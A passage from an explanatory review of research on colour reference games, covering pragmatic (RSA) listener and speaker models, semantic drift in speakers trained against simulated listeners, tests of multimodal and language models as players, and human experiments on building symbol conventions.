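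This has the form of Grice's reasoning, but here it mostly makes up for a fault in the base listener. "True blue" is a perfectly good description of an ordinary blue, and a person would have no trouble with it. The pragmatic listener simply raises the probability of any colour that the base listener tends to miss. When that colour is a distractor, the same correction leads to a wrong choice, which Monroe and colleagues think is why the overall gain was small. They give the full blend's probability for the target as 59%. (Their published weights, applied to the rounded figures in the example, would put the two colours about level.)

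The pragmatic listener still chose the wrong patch for "drab green not the bluer one". The base listener had given the yellowish green a probability of more than 99%, and the pragmatic listener, which starts from the same interpretation of the words, gave it 95%. The base speaker received all three patches together as input. It gave this exact phrase a probability of only about 6 in a billion for the target, but that was 15 times its probability for the greyish blue-green and more than 500 times its probability for the yellowish green. The speaker-derived listener therefore gave the target 94%, which raised the target's probability in the full blend to 63%.

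### The negative weight

Monroe and colleagues tuned the blending powers on held-out rounds. For the blend of the base and pragmatic listeners, the best values were −0.15 for the base listener and 1.15 for the pragmatic one. A negative power reverses the base listener's ranking of the colours. In the "blue" round, the base listener gave the cyan about 10 times the target's probability, and raising both probabilities to the power of −0.15 gives a factor of 1.4 in favour of the target.

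The pragmatic listener's score for a colour is L₀ᵅ / Z. L₀ is the probability that the base listener gives the colour on hearing the real message. Z is the sum of the corresponding L₀ᵅ values for all the alternative messages, so it is large for a colour that many messages would pick out. With α at 0.544, the negative weight changes the score from L₀^0.54 / Z to about L₀^0.48 / Z^1.15 (ignoring the averaging over draws). The fit of the real message then counts for less, and the correction for colours that are easy to describe counts for more. Monroe and colleagues conclude that their pragmatic model was "not quite pragmatic enough".

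The evidence for that is thin. The negative weight raised accuracy from 83.95% to 83.98%, or about five rounds. In the full blend, the base listener also has a positive weight, through its pairing with the speaker-derived listener, that is larger than the negative one. Its overall power is therefore 0.17, compared with 0.25 for the speaker-derived listener and 0.59 for the pragmatic one.

### A pragmatic speaker that sounds like the base speaker

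The pragmatic speaker inside this system can also produce messages, and Monroe and colleagues found no real difference between these and the base speaker's. Both speakers averaged 2.0, 2.8 and 3.7 words in far, split and close rounds. In the same order, comparatives appeared in 3.6%, 8.8% and 13.1% of the base speaker's messages, and in 4.2%, 9.0% and 13.7% of the pragmatic speaker's. People use comparatives most often in split rounds, but both speakers used them most often in close rounds.

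The pragmatic speaker's design probably explains this. It chooses among messages sampled from the base speaker, which had already learned from people to produce more detailed messages when the colours are similar. It also only weakly favours messages that are more likely to succeed. With α at 0.544, a message that is certain to succeed is only about 1.5 times as likely to be chosen as one that succeeds half the time. The comparison counted words and grammatical forms, so it would not detect a change from "light blue" to "true blue". Testing whether the pragmatic speaker was any more informative would require giving both speakers' messages to a listener.

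### Learning from what speakers leave out

Monroe and colleagues trained their networks first and added pragmatic reasoning afterwards, whereas McDowell and Goodman used it during the listener's training as well. Suppose a speaker describes a target as "dark blue". A literal learner infers only that "dark blue" fits the target better than it fits the distractors. A pragmatic learner also takes into account that the speaker could have typed just "blue", which is shorter and which people have used for similar colours. The speaker probably avoided "blue" because it fits a distractor as well, so the learner also gets evidence about what "blue" means on its own.

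Their network takes a message and a single colour and gives a degree of fit, ℒ, between 0 and 1. The RSA equations turn these fits into a pragmatic listener's choice, and training adjusts the network to make that choice as accurate as possible. For a message u and target t, it tries to maximise:

log L₁(t | u) = α [log ℒ(u, t) − log Z₀] − log Z₁ − log Z₂ + constant

Z₀ is the message's total fit to the three colours, so a literal learner would maximise the part in square brackets. Z₁ is large when the alternative messages would also have led a literal listener to the target. The network can reduce it by scoring "blue" as a fit for the distractors too, which is what a listener would infer from the speaker not saying "blue". Z₂ is large when the speaker would have sent the same message for the other colours.

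The alternatives came from a separate network that describes one colour at a time. McDowell and Goodman trained it only on rounds in which the human listener had chosen correctly, and drew ten messages per candidate. Their test results, averaged over four training runs, were:

| Listener | Patches | Grids |
|---|---|---|
| No pragmatic reasoning | 86.56% | 54.43% |
| Reasoning at use only | 86.71% | 54.55% |
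| Reasoning in training and at use | 87.71% | 62.00% |

On patches, the last figure is also 0.73 points above that of Monroe and colleagues' full blend. Adding reasoning at use barely helped a network trained literally. On grids, reasoning in training added more than seven points, in line with McDowell and Goodman's prediction. The size of that gain is uncertain because the grid test had only 977 rounds from 18 games. Even the best listener scored about 31 points below people.

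On patches, pragmatic training helped more when there was less data. On grids, it helped with nearly every amount of data, but not in close rounds with the smallest training set, perhaps because a learner can't infer much from a speaker not saying "blue" until it has some idea of what "blue" means.

Pragmatic training also changed the learned meanings. Words applied more loosely and their regions had smoother edges, because the listener could use reasoning to narrow them down in each round. A literal listener that used these meanings would probably be less accurate. The two systems' values of α aren't interchangeable either. McDowell and Goodman's listener worked best with α at 8, which makes a message that is twice as effective 256 times as likely, before allowing for how often people use it.

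### Speakers that learn to be informative

Scoring a speaker is harder than scoring a listener, because many different messages can be right. For the Chinese game, Monroe and colleagues turned each speaker into a listener with Bayes' rule and measured how often it found the target from human messages. Their English speaker scored 83.06%, while their Chinese speaker, trained on about a tenth as much data, scored 67.75%. Training one speaker on both languages raised the Chinese score to 72.89% and lowered the English one to 81.43%. But adding only about as much English data as there was Chinese data made the Chinese score much worse.

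This score is easy to obtain because it needs no new participants, but it ignores the messages that the speaker would write. Monroe and colleagues point out that this matters little for a network trained to imitate people but could matter a lot for other kinds of speaker.

White, Mu and Goodman (2020), in *Learning to refer informatively by amortizing pragmatic reasoning*, trained a speaker of the other kind. To amortise reasoning is to pay for it once, during training, and not in every round. Their procedure was:

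1. Train an internal listener on human descriptions, then freeze it.
2. Have the speaker look at all three patches and write a message.
3. Ask the internal listener how probable the target is, given the message.
4. Adjust the speaker to raise that probability, with a small penalty for length.

Step 4 is the obstacle because words are discrete, and training can't move "blue" slightly towards "teal". White and colleagues used an approximation called Gumbel-softmax, which treats the choice of each word as a continuous quantity when calculating the adjustments, so the speaker gets a separate correction for each word. A speaker trained only on whether the listener succeeded, using a trial-and-error method called REINFORCE, failed to learn the colour game at all.

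The amortised speaker succeeded in 94% of rounds with a neural listener trained on separate data, compared with 67% for a speaker that described the target without seeing the distractors. It also scored higher than the human descriptions, but this doesn't show that it communicates better than people do, because the neural listener may have picked the wrong colour when given good human descriptions.

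White and colleagues also trained a speaker that saw the context but only imitated the descriptions it was given. It was only somewhat better than the speaker that ignored context. In a parallel game with coloured shapes, it did poorly when the target had a colour, shape or combination that never appeared in training, while the amortised speaker came closest to a full RSA calculation. They conclude that the imitating speaker had mostly learned to memorise.

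Rewarding success can also encourage long messages. *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* started from a pretrained vision-language model whose descriptions of objects in photographs led people to the target 75.2% of the time. Training it with an ordinary simulated listener raised this to up to 86% but lengthened the descriptions to up to 24.4 words on average. Training it with simulated eye movements raised success to only 80.0% but made the descriptions much shorter. One of the reward schemes credits only the words up to the point where the simulated gaze reaches the target, so the speaker gains nothing by continuing.

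### Choosing a design

| System | When it reasons about alternatives | Source of alternatives | Where context comes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monroe and colleagues (2017) | At use | A speaker that sees all three patches | The base speaker sees it; the base listener doesn't |
| McDowell and Goodman | In training and at use | A speaker that sees one colour at a time | Only when the equations compare the fits |
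| White and colleagues | Neither | None | The speaker sees it |

Including pragmatic reasoning in training is most useful when data is scarce or the descriptions are complicated. It doesn't save time during play, because the listener still has to sample alternatives in every round. An amortised speaker writes its message in one go, which suits a program that has to respond quickly, but White and colleagues expect that very unfamiliar situations may still need explicit reasoning.

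The source of the alternatives affects what the listener can infer. A speaker model given all the patches will seldom produce "blue" when two of them are blue, because people seldom type it in that case. Yet "blue" may be the unsaid word the listener should consider. A speaker model given one colour at a time will produce it freely, so this simpler model may be the better source for training a listener, although none of these studies compares the two directly.

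A network that never sees the patches together can't learn that "drab" means something different beside a brighter green. Seeing them together helps even when the speaker produces only a single word. In *NeLLCom-Lex*, neural speakers that saw the distractors chose the same colour name as the human speaker 79% of the time, compared with 75% for those that did not.

More recent projects often start with a large pretrained model, which already knows English but whose earlier training also affects how it writes messages. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025), speaker models without further training needed a sample game in the prompt, because otherwise they wrote very long messages that sometimes had nothing to do with the image. Loyola and colleagues adapted to each listener model without any training, by choosing degree words to suit it.

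### Drift from human language

White and colleagues' procedure doesn't require the amortised speaker to write like a person. They scored its messages with a language model trained on the players' descriptions and found them less probable than messages from speakers that had learned by imitation. They couldn't tell whether the messages were creative or just malformed. Researchers call this movement away from human usage semantic drift.

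Wang, White and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate your listeners! Robust communication-based training for pragmatic speakers*, used a game with coloured shapes to trace one cause of drift. When the speaker could use only the game's 15 words, it succeeded in 90% of new rounds with the listener it had trained with and 80% with a separate listener. When it could use any of about 51,000 word pieces, it succeeded in 94% of rounds with the training listener but only 36% with the separate one, where guessing would give 33%. Only 1% of the pieces it used belonged to the game's vocabulary. The training listener had never seen the other pieces but still interpreted them with great confidence, so the speaker learned a nonsense code that worked only with that listener.

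Wang and colleagues largely fixed this by averaging the judgements of up to 30 separately trained listeners. The listeners agreed about ordinary descriptions but disagreed about nonsense, so nonsense no longer received a high reward. The share of word pieces from the game's vocabulary rose from 1% to 48%.

More listeners don't always help, however. Zhang and colleagues first trained speakers and listeners on one-word names from the Stanford recordings, then had them play together, which raised success from 87% to 94%. But the programs' use of colour words drifted away from people's. The average CIELAB distance between the typical colours that people and programs give the same word rose from 10.3 to 39.7, and it reached 49.2 with 30 listeners.

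The results probably differ because Wang and colleagues kept their listeners fixed, while Zhang and colleagues' listeners kept learning and could adopt the speaker's new meanings. According to *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025), a fixed listener largely prevents drift, though a speaker may still exploit statistical quirks in the listener's behaviour. Zhang and colleagues had more success when they repeated the examples of each rare name until it had 200, which reduced drift to 27.1 with one listener and 27.7 with 30.

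Success rates alone do not show how training by play changes a speaker's use of words. In *NeLLCom-Lex*, two speakers used "olive" for a colour that a person had called "sage". After further training by play, one called it "purple" and the other "gray". A builder should therefore compare the typical colour of each word before and after training by play, and give people a sample of the messages.

### Errors that speaker and listener share

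A speaker and listener can also do well together because they make the same mistakes. In the "blue" round, the base listener took "light blue" and "bright blue" to mean the cyan with near certainty. A speaker rewarded when that listener chooses correctly would learn to avoid both terms for an ordinary blue, regardless of how people would interpret them.

Testing with a separately trained listener catches mistakes specific to one network. White and colleagues split their training data into thirds. They used one third to train the speaker and its internal listener, another to train a listener used to decide when to stop training, and the last to train the listeners used for the final scores. But all these listeners had the same design and were trained on the same kind of data, so they may share weaknesses that people don't have.

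Shared weaknesses can look like human behaviour. White and colleagues found that their neural speakers, like people, mentioned colour more often than shape when describing coloured shapes. They attribute this to the listener network, which recognised colours better than shapes. *Color Overmodification Emerges from Data-Driven Learning and Pragmatic Reasoning* (2022) also found unnecessary colour words in neural speakers, although the speakers' training data paired every game with the shortest sufficient description. A preference for colour is therefore poor evidence that a program chooses its words for the same reasons as a person.

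### Leaks between training and test data

If rounds from one pair of players appear in both training and test data, a program can score well by learning that pair's habits. McDowell and Goodman, like Monroe and colleagues, kept each game whole when they split the data. White and colleagues give only the proportions of their split of the colour data, 42 to 3 to 1. If they split it by round, their "separate" listeners may have learned from the same players as the speaker.

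Even if each pair's games are kept together, someone who played with several partners can appear in both the training and test data. Assigning each person to only one part of the data would prevent this, but it is awkward because everyone linked through a chain of shared partners would have to go in the same part. A simpler check is to score the program again on only the test games in which neither player appears in the training data. If it is noticeably less accurate on these than on other test games of similar difficulty, it has probably learned something about particular players.

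## Testing multimodal and language models as players

Monroe and colleagues' networks learned their colour words from recordings of the game. General-purpose language models can already use these words, and multimodal models, which accept images as well as text, can also take the colour patches as input. An experimenter can therefore have such a model play a round without first training it on the game.

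### Nine models read the recordings

Junker, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Are Multimodal Large Language Models Pragmatically Competent Listeners*, did this with nine open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The models played the listener in the recorded rounds of the Stanford patch game and of McDowell and Goodman's grid game. For each round, the researchers put the three patches or grids side by side in one image, in the order that the human listener had seen. They added the whole written exchange between the two players and asked whether the speaker meant the left, middle or right one. These are the percentages of correct choices for five of the models, with each model's size in billions of parameters:

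| Listener | Patches, all | Far | Split | Close | Grids, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro 1B | 36.1 | 38.1 | 35.4 | 34.8 | 33.3 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 72B | 62.3 | 75.8 | 59.9 | 51.2 | 39.9 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B | 80.3 | 93.1 | 77.4 | 70.2 | 37.9 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 83.0 | 94.1 | 81.1 | 73.8 | 45.2 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 87.5 | 95.1 | 86.9 | 80.3 | 66.5 |
| People | 90.0 | 97.0 | 89.7 | 83.3 | 92.7 |

Larger Qwen models did better than smaller ones, but size doesn't explain all the results, since LLaVA 34B beat LLaVA 72B by 18 points on patches. The LLaVA models are built on different language models, which probably matters more than size.

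Without any training on the game, Qwen2-VL 72B roughly matched McDowell and Goodman's best listener, which had learned from thousands of recorded rounds. (That listener's scores come from held-out rounds only, so small differences mean little.)

Junker and colleagues also separately scored the simplest exchanges, which had at most five words, at least a third of them basic colour terms. The models did only slightly better on these, but for Qwen2-VL 72B the improvement was largest in close rounds. In those rounds, it trailed people by 3.0 points across all exchanges and by 1.1 points on the simple ones. Much of its remaining difficulty with similar patches may therefore come from longer or less ordinary descriptions, although speakers may also write less when the colours are easier to tell apart.

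### "Orange", comparatives and negation

Junker and colleagues give eight models' answers to a few difficult rounds. In one, "orange" applied to the target but also to a distractor that a speaker would more likely have called "red". All four LLaVA models and the smaller Janus model chose the wrong patch. As in the "blue" and "teal" problem, a listener can find the target by reasoning that a speaker who meant the other patch would probably have used its better name, "red". The three models that answered correctly may not have reasoned this way, because the target may simply have been a better example of orange.

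In another round, the speaker used a comparative. The target was on the right, but all eight models chose the left patch. Matching the words to each patch separately helps little with a comparative.

A third description combined a negation with a graded colour term, and only three of the eight models found the target. Negation misleads any listener that only matches words to colours, because the word after "not" usually describes a distractor.

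The researchers picked these rounds by hand, so the examples don't show how common each kind of error is. Monroe and colleagues' automatic labels for comparatives, superlatives and negation would make it easy to count the errors involving each form. Applying the same labels to the human listeners' choices would show whether these forms are especially hard for models or hard for people too.

### Position words in the grids

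The models made a cruder error with the grids. One speaker wrote "the right bottom is a bright purplish blue" about the grid on the left, and all eight models answered "right", apparently mistaking a position inside the grid for the position of the grid itself.

To see how general this was, Junker and colleagues picked out the grid exchanges that contained exactly one of the words "left", "middle" and "right". The target's position is random, so a model should give that same word as its answer about a third of the time. The table shows how often two of the models did, in per cent:

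| Word in the exchange | LLaVA 34B repeats it | Qwen2-VL 72B repeats it | Qwen2-VL 72B is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Left" | 92.5 | 47.4 | 71.0 |
| "Middle" | 99.5 | 69.0 | 55.8 |
| "Right" | 90.5 | 35.9 | 74.9 |

LLaVA 34B nearly always repeated the word, and its accuracy in these rounds was about one third, no better than guessing. Qwen2-VL 72B had trouble mainly with "middle", which it gave as its answer in 69.0% of the rounds with that word. If the middle grid was the target in a third of those rounds, the model wrongly answered "middle" in at least 35.7% of them. It was wrong in 44.2% of them, so at least four fifths of its errors were wrong answers of "middle".

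The grid scores are therefore poor evidence of how well these models understand colour words. Labelling the grids A, B and C would remove the most obvious source of confusion.

### What 87.5% leaves open

Parts of the set-up may have hurt the models' performance. Junker and colleagues suggest that a separate image for each patch or grid could let a model see it better. Their prompt also listed the possible answers in a fixed order, and some models tend to choose the first label, "left". The models were also overhearers, so unlike the human listeners, they could not ask questions.

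A bigger problem for interpreting the score is that players can solve most rounds by picking the colour that best fits the literal description, as Monroe and colleagues' base listener showed by reaching 83% accuracy. Junker and colleagues did not separate these rounds from those that need reasoning about the speaker, and they acknowledge that the distinction is not always clear.

An approximate separation is possible with existing data. The base listener chose wrongly in about 5,000 of the 31,000 rounds outside its training set. The best test of a model's use of context is the subset of these 5,000 rounds that people got right, excluding those the base listener missed only because of a rare word.

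### Newer models

The models in that test are well behind today's, and the closest test of a newer commercial model uses the grids. Ali, Sieker and colleagues (2026), in *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty*, gave 500 grid rounds to GPT-5-mini, a small model from OpenAI, and to two newer Qwen models. They showed the models only the speaker's first message and took the majority of five answers. GPT-5-mini was right in 91% of rounds and Qwen2.5-VL 72B in 77%, compared with 94% for people. The wide gap on grids was evidently a weakness of particular models, not of multimodal models in general.

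Nobody seems to have published a current frontier model's score on the colour patches. Recent studies of the Stanford recordings, such as the one by Zhang and colleagues, train small networks instead. Earlier models did much worse on grids than on patches, and GPT-5-mini did so well on grids that today's best models would probably come close to people on patches too. But patches depend more on fine differences between colours, so this should be tested.

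Ali and colleagues also told the models to ask a question whenever they were uncertain. GPT-5-mini asked in 13% of rounds. It mostly chose sensible rounds to ask in, since it had got only 71% of those rounds right when it had to answer. In the rounds it did answer, it was right 94% of the time. Humans were also right 94% of the time, but their figure covers every round, including the hard ones.

Qwen2.5-VL 72B asked questions in 24% of rounds. In the 500-round sample, it had been no less accurate on these rounds than on the others, though in the full data it had been less accurate. After one of the researchers answered its 116 questions, only 42% of which were relevant to the task, its accuracy on those rounds fell from 78% to 74%. The drop amounts to four rounds and could be chance, but the answers didn't help much.

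More recent models have played the listener with other kinds of picture. Wang and Rambow (2026), in *When Seeing Is Not Enough*, tested eight models on photographs of dogs and baskets and on tangrams, which are abstract figures made of simple geometric pieces. The listener had to find each target among 12 to 18 pictures. The descriptions came from recorded human games, and another model, GPT-5.4, answered the listener's questions. These are the percentages correct for the two strongest listeners:

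| What the listener gets | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A full description, no questions | 87.5 | 65.8 |
| A full description and optional questions | 89.9 | 69.5 |
| One vague detail and optional questions | 89.0 | 71.4 |
| No description, only yes/no questions | 56.7 | 59.7 |

Both models could make up for a vague description by asking questions, but they did worst when they had to rely on questions alone. Even using the best result for each set of pictures, Gemini scored 6.8 points below people and GPT-5.5 25.3 points below. The comparison somewhat favours people, because for some of the pictures Wang and Rambow kept only games in which the human players had done well.

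The models generally did better with descriptions from GPT-5.4 than with those from people. A high score between two models therefore does not guarantee that either can play well with a person.

### Guessing a colour from its name

Loyola and colleagues designed ColorRef, a game with no distractors. The guesser, a text-only language model (Qwen3-14B), reads a colour name such as "faded old rose" and writes a colour code. A program that knows the target compares the guess with it and replies with up to three corrections, such as "Make it darker and more green", and the guesser tries again. The game tests whether a model can turn words into a colour and then adjust it, but not whether it can interpret a description in light of other candidates.

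Across 1,000 names, three rounds of corrections reduced the average error from 42.33 to 22.15 units of ΔE76. But only 38 of the final guesses were within 5 units of the target, up from 5 of the first guesses.

An error of 22 units could still be small enough for an easy round with patches. A listener that picks the patch nearest its guess will always pick the target if every distractor is more than twice the error, or about 44 units, from the target. With closer distractors, the result depends on the direction of the error.

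Part of the error may come from the data rather than the model. The colour names were submitted by users of a website, and each name in the data has only one recorded colour. Nobody knows how many people would pick the same colour for "dreamy kiss". Abstract names like this one started furthest from their targets, at 51.64 units on average, but ended at 23.51, close to the 22.02 for names with a clear colour word.

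The corrections in this game specify a direction but no distance. Loyola and colleagues studied distance in a separate task that gave the model a starting colour and one instruction. The table compares two rules for choosing a phrase, based on the typical steps given earlier for Qwen3-14B (1.1 units for "a little more red", 6.8 for "somewhat" and 76.3 for "much"). The fixed rule uses "a little" for distances below 9 units and "much" for distances above 18. The matched rule uses the phrase whose typical step is closest to the distance needed.

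| Redder by | Fixed rule | Error left | Matched rule | Error left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 units | "A little" | 4.9 | "Somewhat" | 0.8 |
| 24 units | "Much" | 52.3 | "Somewhat" | 17.2 |

In the second row, the fixed rule leaves the guess more than twice as far from the target as before the correction, although the model moved in the right direction and took its largest step for the strongest word. A step of length s straight towards a target at distance d leaves an error of |d − s|, so it helps only if s is less than 2d.

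In tests on 128 new starting colours, Qwen3-14B's average error with matched wording was little more than half its average error with the fixed rule. Gemma 4 12B improved about as much, with an average error of 5.89 units with matched wording and 11.06 with the fixed rule. The benefit came mainly from the 24-unit targets, and the median change was zero.

The fixed rule was also a weak baseline. Gemma's average error was only 8.36 when the wording just named the direction, as in "more red", so a badly chosen degree word can be worse than none. For Qwen the difference was small (11.91 against 12.36). Loyola and colleagues have not yet tried matched wording in the full game with colour names.

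### What earlier rounds add

Human listeners can usually draw on earlier rounds with the same speaker. Tan and colleagues used recorded games, played with 12 tangrams rather than colours, to measure how much this history helps four open-weight models. Adding the earlier rounds of the same game to the prompt raised the models' accuracy from barely above chance to about 80%.

With history from other games, the models reached only 30–50%. They also did poorly with history from the same game if the researchers removed every earlier round about the target shape. So the models benefited mainly from seeing what the same players had already called the target shape. The models also had an advantage over the people in the study, because their prompt included the correct answer to every earlier round, while people learned only whether their own choices were right.

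In the Stanford colour game, targets rarely repeat, so a model can't look up what the speaker called the same target last time. From earlier rounds, it can only learn how the speaker uses words in general, such as whether they ever say "teal". The tangram results give little reason to expect this to help much. Running the patch rounds with and without the pair's earlier rounds in the prompt would show whether it does.

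### Models as speakers

Most tests of general-purpose models as speakers use photographs. Ma, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Are Not Pragmatically Competent in Referring Expression Generation*, marked one object in each of 1,485 photographs and asked eight models to describe it so that a person could pick it out. Human listeners then saw the photograph without the mark. Using descriptions by GPT-4o, the best of these models, they found the object 59.8% of the time, compared with about 90% for human descriptions.

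GPT-4o had trouble mostly when the photograph contained distractors, meaning other objects of the same kind. It succeeded 83% of the time without them but only 48% of the time with them. Its descriptions were also wordy. Even in the successful ones, about 90% of the words did nothing to identify the object, compared with less than 10% for people. Asking GPT-4o to be brief reduced this share to 53%, but its success rate also fell, to 52%.

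Ma and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to a colour game. They drew pairs of simple shapes in which the target was always the lighter, smaller, left-hand and square one, so any one of those four words would identify it. They varied the other shape. People chose "lighter" more often when the two shapes differed more in lightness, but the choices of three LLaVA models changed much less. A speaker in a colour game needs this sensitivity because the most useful word depends on how the distractors differ from the target.

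Training with simulated listeners helps, but the speakers in *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* still did worse than people, whose descriptions succeeded 92.5% of the time and averaged 3.4 words. One trained speaker did well with a machine listener but noticeably worse with human listeners.

Newer models succeed more often but are still wordy. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, had 45 pairs of GPT-5 players describe tangram pieces on a board of 20, where some pieces had the same outline but differed in colour or size. The pairs succeeded in 95.0% of rounds, compared with 99.8% for human pairs. A wrong choice lost points but did not end the round, so these rates can include rounds solved after a wrong guess. The models used about 129 words per round and people about 21, and the models' descriptions did not get shorter with practice.

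The GPT-5 partners used many of the same words as each other, evidently because the models shared a way of describing things from the start. To test whether partners were adapting to one another, the researchers compared rounds from different pairs in which the players described the same piece at a similar stage of the game. The overlap was just as high between models that had never played together. Human partners, by contrast, shared more words with each other than with strangers.

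### A checklist for a fair test

Anyone planning a new test with colour patches could check it against these points:

1. Shuffle the positions. Three patches can appear in six orders, and running each round in all six, with neutral labels, shows how often the order changes the answer. A model that always picks the first patch will then score exactly one third.
2. Try both images and colour values. A model that fails with images but succeeds with coordinates probably has trouble seeing the colours, not understanding the words. The format of the values matters too. In one of Loyola and colleagues' comparisons, Qwen3-14B's average error after three corrections was 35.28 units when it worked in CIELAB coordinates, but 23.16 when the prompt also explained the axes.
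3. Change the distractors and keep the message, as in the example with "the medium one". Include some rounds in which a literal listener and a pragmatic one would choose different patches.
4. Give people and models the same chance to interact. Either let the model ask questions and have a person answer them, or compare it with people who can only read the transcript. In both cases, the score should cover every round, including those in which the model asks.
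5. Use human listeners for model speakers. The program that Ma and colleagues tried as a listener agreed with people only about two thirds of the time on whether a description worked. Several people should read each description, with human descriptions of the same targets mixed in.
6. Collect new rounds. The Stanford recordings have been public for years, so a model may have seen them in training, answers included. Shuffling the patches makes a remembered "left" useless, but a model could still remember which colour went with a phrase, especially if the prompt gives colours as numbers, as the recordings do. New colours from the same sampling procedure, with new human descriptions, would avoid this. If a model did much worse on the new rounds than on the old ones while people did equally well on both, its old score probably owed something to memory.

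## How human pairs build a colour code without shared words

The players in the Stanford game had already learned what "blue" meant, and so had the language models that researchers later tested on it. To see how a signal first gets a meaning, an experimenter has to stop players from using words. This also leaves room for scores to improve, because pairs without words start not far above chance.

The conventions that such pairs build are partly arbitrary, as Müller, Winters and Morin point out in *The Influence of Shared Visual Context on the Successful Emergence of Conventions* (2019). People stick to a convention largely because it has worked before, and a different signal could have done the same job. Signals that mean nothing to people beforehand are hard to find, so an experimenter has to work out how much of a pair's success comes from the convention and how much from what the signal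 already suggested.

### Black-and-white symbols for colours

Müller and colleagues gave speakers 39 black-and-white symbols to identify one of four colours. They chose symbols that each suggest several colours, such as a crystal, which could be a gemstone of any colour. The 52 participants, all with typical colour vision, played in 26 pairs. The two players in each pair sat in separate soundproof rooms with linked tablets and kept the same roles for 64 rounds.

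The colours differed only in hue, and neighbouring colours in a set were 45 degrees apart on the colour wheel, so they were easy to distinguish. The speaker could send as many symbols as they liked. The listener could draw a circle to show that they understood, an arrow to ask for more, or an hourglass to warn that time was running out.

Nobody told the players whether a choice was right, and the speaker never saw which colour the listener had picked. The listener therefore couldn't memorise correct answers, but could still learn the code by comparing rounds. Suppose the speaker sends a planet when the colours are blue, purple, pink and red, and sends it again when they are green, turquoise, blue and purple. If the speaker is consistent, the planet probably means blue or purple, the only colours in both sets.

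In half of the pairs the speaker saw all four colours, and in the other half only the target. Both players knew which arrangement they had. A second experiment repeated the comparison with 48 new pairs. These are the shares of correct choices, where guessing would give 25%:

| | Speaker sees all four colours | Speaker sees only the target |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 65% | 51% |
| Second experiment | 52% | 39% |

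If listeners guessed whenever they didn't know the answer, they knew it in about 53% and 35% of rounds in the first experiment, and in 36% and 19% in the second. Individual pairs varied far more than this, from 31% to 86% correct in the first experiment.

Pairs improved over the 64 rounds in both arrangements. Müller and colleagues had predicted that pairs would improve faster when the speaker could see the distractors, but neither experiment showed any sign of this. Pairs did better when the speaker could see the distractors, but by about the same margin throughout. This would be expected if seeing the distractors mainly helps the speaker compose each message. In one example round, a speaker who saw all four colours used three different symbols to specify a dark blue. In another, a speaker who saw only a purple patch tried the symbols for a sweet and then a rainbow, and the pair ran out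 of time.

As in games with words, this effect of the distractors doesn't prove that speakers had the listener in mind. Giving the two players different distractors would be a better test, but Müller and colleagues decided against it, partly because they would probably have had to deceive the participants.

After the first experiment, the players listed the symbols they remembered and what each had meant. Most symbols stood for colours, but some stood for lightness, and five speakers used a plus sign to tell the listener to mix two colours. No symbol stood for the same single colour in every pair. The two players in a pair gave the same meaning for 6.2 symbols on average when the speaker had seen all the colours, and for 4.1 when the speaker had seen only the target.

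### New colours halfway through

For the second experiment, Müller and colleagues used a circle of 32 colours, each 7.8 CIEDE2000 units from its neighbours. They kept 23 of the symbols and dropped those that nearly everybody or hardly anybody had used. For the first 32 rounds, all the colours came from one half of the circle. Then, without warning, they came from the other half, so a pair that had settled on symbols for yellows and greens might now need symbols for blues and purples.

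When the speaker could see the distractors, accuracy dipped just after the switch and then recovered. Speakers in both arrangements mostly reused symbols, and 91% of an average message after the switch consisted of symbols they had already used. Speakers who saw only the target reused more of their old symbols than those who saw all the colours (73%, compared with 64%). They did worse when old symbols made up more of the message, while speakers who saw all the colours did better when they reused more.

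Müller and colleagues conclude that conventions generalise better when the players can see the same colours. But the statistical evidence for the difference is weak (p = 0.045), and there is another explanation. A speaker who sees the distractors can tell when an old symbol is enough and when to add a new one, even if the code itself is no better.

A questionnaire at the end asked both players which symbols they had used for each of the 32 colours. Their answers showed no clear difference in agreement between the two arrangements, but this doesn't settle the question, because many players, especially listeners, couldn't remember, and 18% of the comparisons were missing.

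### The Color Game app

In the laboratory, players cannot switch partners, even when they fail to understand each other. Morin, Winters and colleagues (2018) argue in *The “Color Game” App* that this leaves out an important feature of real communication, the ability to look for someone who understands you better. They turned the task into a free phone game, which ran from spring 2018 to April 2019.

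The app used the same kind of circle of 32 colours, with 35 symbols that players unlocked as they earned points. Each set contained four colours spaced four steps apart on the circle, such as colours 1, 5, 9 and 13. Players chose their own partners and could play live or leave a batch of ten messages for someone else to solve later. After each batch, the app showed the listener how many answers were right but not which ones.

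In *An overview of the “Color Game” App project*, Morin, Winters and colleagues describe a cleaned dataset of 347,606 rounds by 2,535 players from more than 100 countries. Average success rose from about 4 rounds in 10 to about 7 in 10 over the first five weeks, then levelled off.

A pair's success was more closely related to the number of rounds they had played together than to the players' total experience. This suggests that players improved at least partly by developing conventions with particular partners. If they had only become better at guessing or at choosing intuitive symbols, those skills should have carried over to any partner. Pairs with very long joint histories often got 80% right.

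This points to conventions between partners, but the players were free to leave. A pair that does well from the start has more reason to continue, so success may partly cause joint experience. According to the overview, this is unlikely because pairs with less joint experience seldom scored so high. Following the same pairs from their first round and measuring how much each one improves would be a better check.

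The game's designers also divided players into two groups that could never play with each other, hoping each would develop its own dialect. Only 2 to 5 of the 35 symbols differed between the groups, and only slightly. Perhaps people everywhere associate the same colours with a butterfly or a drop of water, so the groups had little room to diverge. Or perhaps pairs did develop different codes, but these never spread through a whole group. The designers asked 960 other people which colours and symbols they would match, which should help to decide between these explanations, but that analysis was unfinished when they wrote the overview.

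### What scale costs

The evidence is narrower than it looks from the number of rounds, because just 88 German speakers sent the messages in 122,116 of them, or 35% of the cleaned data. The app did not test colour vision, and the experimenters had no control over phone screens. A bug let some players solve the same puzzle repeatedly, and the team discarded those rounds. They closed the game a month early because traffic had fallen so far.

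The app's strongest evidence comes from the conditions it randomised. It chose at random whether the speaker saw one, two, three or all four colours, so bad screens and unusual players should be equally common in each condition. According to the overview, success depended less on how many colours the speaker saw than on how much the speaker could infer from them about the rest of the set. For example, a speaker who sees colours 1 and 13 can work out that the others are 5 and 9, whereas colours 5 and 9 fit three different sets. The effect also varied with the target's position in the set, which the researchers had not predicted.

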